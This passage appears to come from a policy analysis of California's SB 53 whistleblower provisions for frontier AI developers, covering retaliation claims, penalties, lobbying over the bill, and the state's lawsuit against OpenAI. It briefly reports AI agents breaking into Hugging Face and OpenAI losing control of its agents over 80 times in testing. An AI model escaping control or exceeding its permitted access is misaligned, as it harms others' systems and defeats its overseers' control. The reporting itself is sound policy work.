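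The Attorney General could pass the employee's report on to the Governor or the Legislature. The Attorney General could also look for a violation the employee had missed, since a company that knows about a danger may have misdescribed it in public or skipped a step in its own frontier AI framework. If there was a violation, the Attorney General could sue for penalties under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

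Otherwise he would need a broader law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes two that he has already tried. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful and fraudulent ones, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither requires the company to have broken a rule written for AI. A case about a model that has never left the company's servers would be harder to make than his case against OpenAI, whose models had already broken into another company.

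### If the company retaliates

Suppose the researcher writes to the Attorney General in March and tells her manager, and in May the company dismisses her for poor performance. She can sue the company herself. The National Law Review contrasts this with breaches of the transparency act, over which only the Attorney General can sue.

She might first ask a court for a temporary order, for example to put her back on the payroll. Under section 1107.1, the court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, a much lower standard than she must meet at trial. The court must also consider whether her dismissal will deter other covered employees from using their rights. The order can last until a court or the labour authorities decide the case, and an appeal does not suspend it. The company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

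At trial, the employee has to show that the law protected her report and that the report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. She has to prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Good reviews up to March and a sudden bad one in April would help her.

The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A redundancy list from February with her name on it might be enough, but complaints about her work that began after the report probably would not be.

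Reporting anonymously through the internal channel makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove, because the employee also has to persuade the court that someone had worked out who she was.

If the researcher wins, the court may make the company pay her attorney's fees, and the Institute expects that she could recover damages too. According to FindLaw, an employer that violates section 1102.5 also owes the employee a penalty of up to $10,000, which the Institute calls meagre beside the $1 million cap for breaches of the transparency act. The researcher may not receive even that, because she reported a danger that broke no law, which may put her case outside section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 sets no penalty of its own.

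| What the company did | Penalty set by these laws | Who receives or recovers it |
|---|---|---|
| Broke its framework, hid an incident or made a false statement | Up to $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers | The Attorney General, by suing |
| Punished an employee for reporting illegality | Up to $10,000 per violation | The employee |
| Punished a covered employee for reporting a lawful catastrophic risk | None specified | – |
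| Failed to run an internal channel | None specified | – |

A large company could incur a $1 million penalty if it describes its internal reporting channel in its published framework and then fails to run it as described. The employee's own lawsuit is probably the better deterrent against retaliation, because senior AI researchers can have a great deal of pay and equity to lose, and a claim for those losses could far exceed $10,000.

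### Notices, contracts and equity

Every frontier developer, large or not, must tell covered employees about their rights. It can post a notice in the workplace, with equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice every year and make sure she acknowledges it. The second method requires the company to decide which employees it considers covered, and a signed acknowledgement would make it awkward for the company to argue later that an employee wasn't covered.

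SB 53 bans contracts that block protected reports or retaliate against a covered employee for making one. Tech Policy Press notes that the provision on restrictive agreements mentions only contracts that prevent disclosure. The distinction matters for equity clawbacks, which don't prohibit people from speaking but let the company take back their shares if they do.

A clause that cancelled an employee's shares because she had gone to the Attorney General would almost certainly be illegal, since using it would be retaliation. But if a clause were triggered by any public criticism, SB 53 would not stop a company from using it against someone who had spoken to a newspaper, because the act does not protect disclosures to newspapers. If a company had discretion over who may sell shares and refused a former employee without giving a reason, the refusal would also be hard to challenge, even assuming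 SB 53 protects former employees.

OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily given up some of these powers. AIWI reports that after the 2024 controversy over its exit agreements, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where the obligation was mutual. Anthropic removed such clauses from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raise safety concerns.

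### Enforcement since January 2026

News coverage is a poor guide to how often employees have used SB 53. Their reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, companies don't have to publish the reports they receive internally, and retaliation disputes often end in private settlement or arbitration. A lack of public cases could mean that nobody has made a report, or that officials and companies are handling reports privately. The Attorney General's first summary should help show which is true, but only in part.

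Outsiders have made public accusations under the act. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had failed to follow its own safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) noted that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk.

The Midas Project made a more detailed accusation in September. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. The published reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.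 That is a fair answer for cybersecurity, which the older framework covers, but not for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

The Midas Project could make this case from published documents, but only an insider would know whether OpenAI had privately assessed loss of control. Section 1102.5 would protect any employee who told the state that OpenAI had not done so, if the employee had reasonable cause to believe this broke the law.

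Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that his department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. He served the subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

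The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* brings the case under the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, and its caption does not cite SB 53. Xinhua reports that it seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, along with court orders, restitution and the surrender of profits. The state could still use SB 53 in the case, because it can treat a breach of another statute as an "unlawful" business practice. The complaint's introduction accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, and a failure to follow its published framework would breach SB 53. It would be harder to argue that OpenAI should have reported the Hugging Face incident to the state, because it is doubtful that the incident met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

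The introduction attributes none of its allegations to a whistleblower's report. It quotes current and former OpenAI employees only for a general warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". It also cites OpenAI's own admission to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua.

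The complaint also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson disputes this account, saying the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The spokesperson also says the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major lab had identified.

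If OpenAI is withholding details, its employees could supply them. Section 1102.5 protects employees who give an investigating public body information that they reasonably believe discloses a violation. The lawsuit may also have widened that protection. The state's attorney general has alleged that testing dangerous models without adequate monitoring is an unfair business practice and a public nuisance, so an employee who sees similar testing has better grounds for believing that it breaks the law. Section 1102.5 would not require her to be a covered employee or to show that more than 50 people were at risk. A ruling for OpenAI would weaken her grounds for that belief.

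## How did companies, trade groups and whistleblower advocates shape and judge the law?

Senator Wiener's first full draft of the whistleblower sections, in February 2025, protected every employee of a frontier AI company. The law that Newsom signed seven months later protects employees who report catastrophic risk only if they work on such risks. Wiener made or accepted the most important cuts on 5 September, after companies raised concerns with his office about leaks and bad publicity.

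### From the February draft to the final text

The 27 February version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applied to any company that had trained a foundation model using at least $100 million worth of computing power. It covered all the company's employees and corporate officers. It also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who were "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk" of critical harm. The final text uses almost the same phrase to limit which employees qualify, and it does not cover contractors.

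| | Draft of 27 February 2025 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | All employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Scale of harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Single incident required | No | Yes |
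| Cyberattacks | Any | Only those without meaningful human oversight |
| Breaches that employees can report | False or misleading statements about managing the risk | Any breach of the transparency act |
| Who must run an internal channel | Every developer under the bill | Large frontier developers |

Some of these changes helped whistleblowers. The casualty threshold fell by half, and employees can now report many more kinds of breach. The February clause on contractors was also weaker than it looks. It defined a contractor as a firm and its managing officer, plus any managers the Labor Commissioner had found responsible for wilfully breaking the law. That wording seems better suited to deciding whom to punish than whom to protect, and a freelance tester might have had trouble qualifying. The San Francisco Public Press therefore overstates this draft's protections when it writes that any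 contractor could qualify in early versions.

Wiener kept the bill's protection for contractors when he added the transparency duties in July. The bill still covered them on 2 September, but amendments on 5 September removed them and limited protection to employees in safety roles.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among a dozen ways Wiener had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns". He had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped independent audits. Without audits, the state has fewer ways to learn that a company has broken its own safety framework. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The amendments thus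 made insiders' reports more important while reducing the number of people who could safely make them. Ordinary employees can still report breaches of the act under section 1102.5, so it is mainly outside testers who lose protection for such reports.

### Who asked for the September changes

The committee did not say whose concerns had led to contractors being removed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the economic and public relations harm if insiders revealed proprietary information. Wiener said he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments. When the newspaper asked which organisations and people had taken part, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

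The newspaper also requested legislative records. The Senate Rules Committee supplied an archive of letters to other committees, in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. The committee released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing an exemption that permits but does not require it to withhold them.

Wiener's office acknowledged that he held discussions before the vote with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic gave the office "technical assistance". Politico reported in July that Wiener had written to several AI companies asking for suggestions to improve the bill.

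Companies probably lobbied for narrower protection and got some of what they wanted from Wiener, but no public record shows who proposed removing contractors from the whistleblower protections. Technical assistance could mean suggesting whistleblower language or explaining how developers measure computing power. Anthropic's later support for the bill is not evidence that it asked for contractors to be removed.

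The changes also came late. When the Assembly committee took up the bill on 11 September, it warned that advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Its list of supporters included the Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy. Both later told the newspaper that the final provisions disappointed or worried them.

### Why Anthropic endorsed the bill

Terms.Law (2026), a legal commentary site, describes Anthropic as the only major AI developer to endorse SB 53 in 2025. In a letter of support reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic praised the bill's "clear whistleblower protections" for reports of breaches and of substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. It wrote that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", though it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones.

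Anthropic argued mainly that competition gives each developer an incentive to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that a legal duty on all large developers removes much of that incentive. A company that publishes worrying test results may lose business to a rival that publishes nothing. Anthropic argued that the incentive grows as models become more powerful.

The argument is sound, but it depends on someone noticing when a company breaks the rules, and often only an insider can. Anthropic did not make this connection in its letter, and it did not comment on the removal of contractors.

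Anthropic gave up fairly little by endorsing the bill, because by its own account it and many competitors already followed the practices the bill would formalise. According to Terms.Law, it went on to back progressively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, which suggests it was not trying to settle for a weak law. The Massachusetts proposal would make leading companies hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk.

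### What the trade groups objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further. They wrote their joint letter after the 5 September changes, so removing contractors had not satisfied them. They objected to having a separate whistleblower standard at all.

Their first argument was that existing law already covered AI safety. California protects employees in every industry who report illegal conduct, and section 6310 of the Labor Code protects those who report unsafe working conditions. However, neither rule helps an employee who discovers that a lawful product could endanger the public.

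The groups also misdescribed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud and breaches of securities rules. They wrote that it protects employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", but those words match the test in the Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers federal employees.

Luskin, one of the law's sharpest critics, gives their argument some unexpected support. She points out that California courts already let employees sue over dismissals that violate public policy, and she thinks this gives AI workers significant rights without SB 53's high thresholds. But the courts require such a policy to rest on a constitutional provision, statute or regulation, so an employee who warned of a danger that no rule addressed could still lose.

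The groups also argued that a special standard for one industry would set a poor precedent and cause confusion. The concern about confusion has some merit, since an AI engineer in California now has to work out whether she is a "covered employee" to know which rights she has. But that confusion comes largely from the law's narrow definition of the term. A general law like New York's would avoid it by protecting reports of public dangers in every industry.

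Finally, the groups complained that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for research, where experts often disagree about what counts as a risk. They wanted a bright line, which in existing law is whether the conduct is illegal. Congress first used nearly the same danger standard for federal employees in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978, so courts have some experience interpreting it, though less experience applying it to new kinds of machines.

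The trade groups feared that employees would read the standard's vague terms too broadly, while Luskin expects companies to argue for narrow readings and make lawsuits long and expensive. Both could be right, but employees take the greater risk because they have to decide whether to speak before any court has interpreted the law.

### Would wider protection cause leaks?

Gandhi has given the fullest public defence of narrow coverage. He cited the risks of unfair use and exposed trade secrets, and told the San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors took seriously the labs' fear of being "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers".

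Margaux Ewen of the Signals Network disagreed, saying that the broadest possible definition of a whistleblower always gives the most protection to both whistleblowers and the people the technology affects. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected that Wiener had "winnowed down" the protections to certain people reporting certain catastrophic threats. Luskin added that employees may keep quiet about reasonable concerns because they doubt those concerns meet the law's thresholds.

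Excluding contractors adds little protection against the public leaks that worry Gandhi, because the law already limits who can receive a protected report. It protects covered employees only when they report to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A contractor who gave test results to a newspaper or a competitor would have had no protection under the February draft either.

Reports to the state carry some risk of a leak, since officials may pass them to other agencies or to the Legislature. But federal law has allowed a similar risk since 2016, when the Defend Trade Secrets Act gave anyone, including a contractor, immunity under trade-secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, and it does not stop a company from ending the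 contract of someone who makes a report.

Gandhi's point about being dragged "in private" is stronger, because wider coverage would allow more people to sue for retaliation, under rules of proof that favour the worker. Some claims would be weak, but even those can force a company to hand over internal documents. The newspaper notes that contractors often outnumber employees in the industry, so covering all of them could add many people who are able to sue.

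That is a reason to limit which contractors qualify. The February draft tried to do so by covering only those who worked on the risk. A better version of that clause would have protected freelance testers who examine models for dangerous behaviour, without covering every contractor who labels data.

The critics also overstate their case in places. Section 1102.5 still protects ordinary employees who report illegal conduct, so SB 53 does not silence them. The newspaper writes that many well-known AI whistleblowers could have lost their jobs under the new law because their roles weren't covered or because they spoke before any harm occurred. A more basic problem is that many of them spoke publicly, for example in the "Right to Warn" letter, and neither the February draft nor the final text protects public statements.

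The critics have a stronger case about contractors, and about employees outside safety roles who discover a danger that breaks no law. A worker in either group who cannot safely tell the Attorney General may say nothing, or may go anonymously to a journalist, which is what the companies most want to avoid.

### OpenAI's changing position

In August 2025, while the Legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, sent Newsom a letter titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed the European Union's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He argued that this would avoid duplication and that federal experts could run tests that a state could not. He did not mention SB 53 or whistleblowers.

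Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the proposal a "free pass" to ignore California's rules. The proposal could also have weakened whistleblower protection indirectly, because if signing another agreement had counted as compliance, an employee who saw her company depart from its published framework might have had no state violation to report. The final act's option is more limited, and OES may accept federal rules as a substitute only if they are at least as strict.

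After Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI began promoting it as a model for other states. The San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI lobbied New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to align that state's AI safety bill with SB 53, as did Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hochul proposed replacing the New York bill with text close to California's, but the New York bill's sponsors preserved stronger accountability provisions. The bill lost its whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law already covered contractors.

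By July 2026, OpenAI wanted every state to adopt three core elements, which Lehane (2026) listed in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*: published safety frameworks and risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He included whistleblower protections only in his list for federal legislation. He accepted that state bills often need further provisions to win votes, but warned that these could lead to "policy creep". A state that adopted only the three core elements would add no whistleblower protections to its existing law.

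In August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Constantin, it was the first major lab to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to have a duty to monitor models in training and testing, and to improve their own security throughout development. Neither Constantin's account nor Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) mentions any request about whistleblowers.

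The proposal may also have suited OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites one chief executive's view that smaller competitors might struggle to absorb the cost of such safeguards. OpenAI said its own safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The proposal could still be a good one, since the July incident had exposed a real gap in the reporting rules.

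In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53. That accurately describes the company's position in 2026, but not its 2025 letter, in which it sought a way around state requirements. Lehane also endorsed four new California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors, and admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them.

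### New state rules and the federal challenge

Newsom has since moved closer to the bill he vetoed in 2024. In September 2026 he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose preamble says SB 53 built on the Report's recommendations. The order also mentions legislation he had just signed to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety risks. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of the vetoed bill, including a "kill switch" for AI systems.

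Newsom's office followed this on 18 November with an announcement about mandatory safety standards and oversight, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Newsom now plans another order that would let agencies carry out new AI rules faster, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026).

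Independent review could restore some of the outside scrutiny that SB 53 lost when Wiener dropped audits, but it also makes the law's exclusion of outsiders more important. A reviewer at a certified organisation may see a model's most dangerous abilities, but SB 53 does not protect her because she does not work for the developer. Unless another law protects her, she would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers suspected violations of the law but not dangers that are legal. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53.

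On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI laws, and threatening to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply. The order did not itself repeal SB 53. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, quoted by the National Law Review, OpenAI had acknowledged that overriding state laws "will require an act of Congress".

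The White House's priorities shifted in 2026. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. The administration later ordered a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency, to test frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. Congress could still override state laws, and the effect on whistleblowers would depend on the wording. If a federal statute displaced only the transparency act, employees would have no breaches of that act to report, but the Labor Code might still protect them when they report catastrophic risk.

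Federal law could also protect whistleblowers more than California does. Luskin favours the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025. It would cover contractors and former employees and set no casualty or monetary threshold. Unlike SB 53, it would also void agreements that force workers into private arbitration.

*Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and colleagues published with the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, is the most detailed public guide to putting SB 53 into practice. They call the law "a critical first step". In their summary, they say California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They do not list wider whistleblower protection, although insiders are an obvious source of information about incidents that companies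 fail to report.

Scott Singer, the guide's lead writer, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar both worked on the 2025 Report, which first set out the approach the guide assesses. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works at OES. The Carnegie Endowment discloses both moves and notes that the two men finished their work on the guide before changing jobs.
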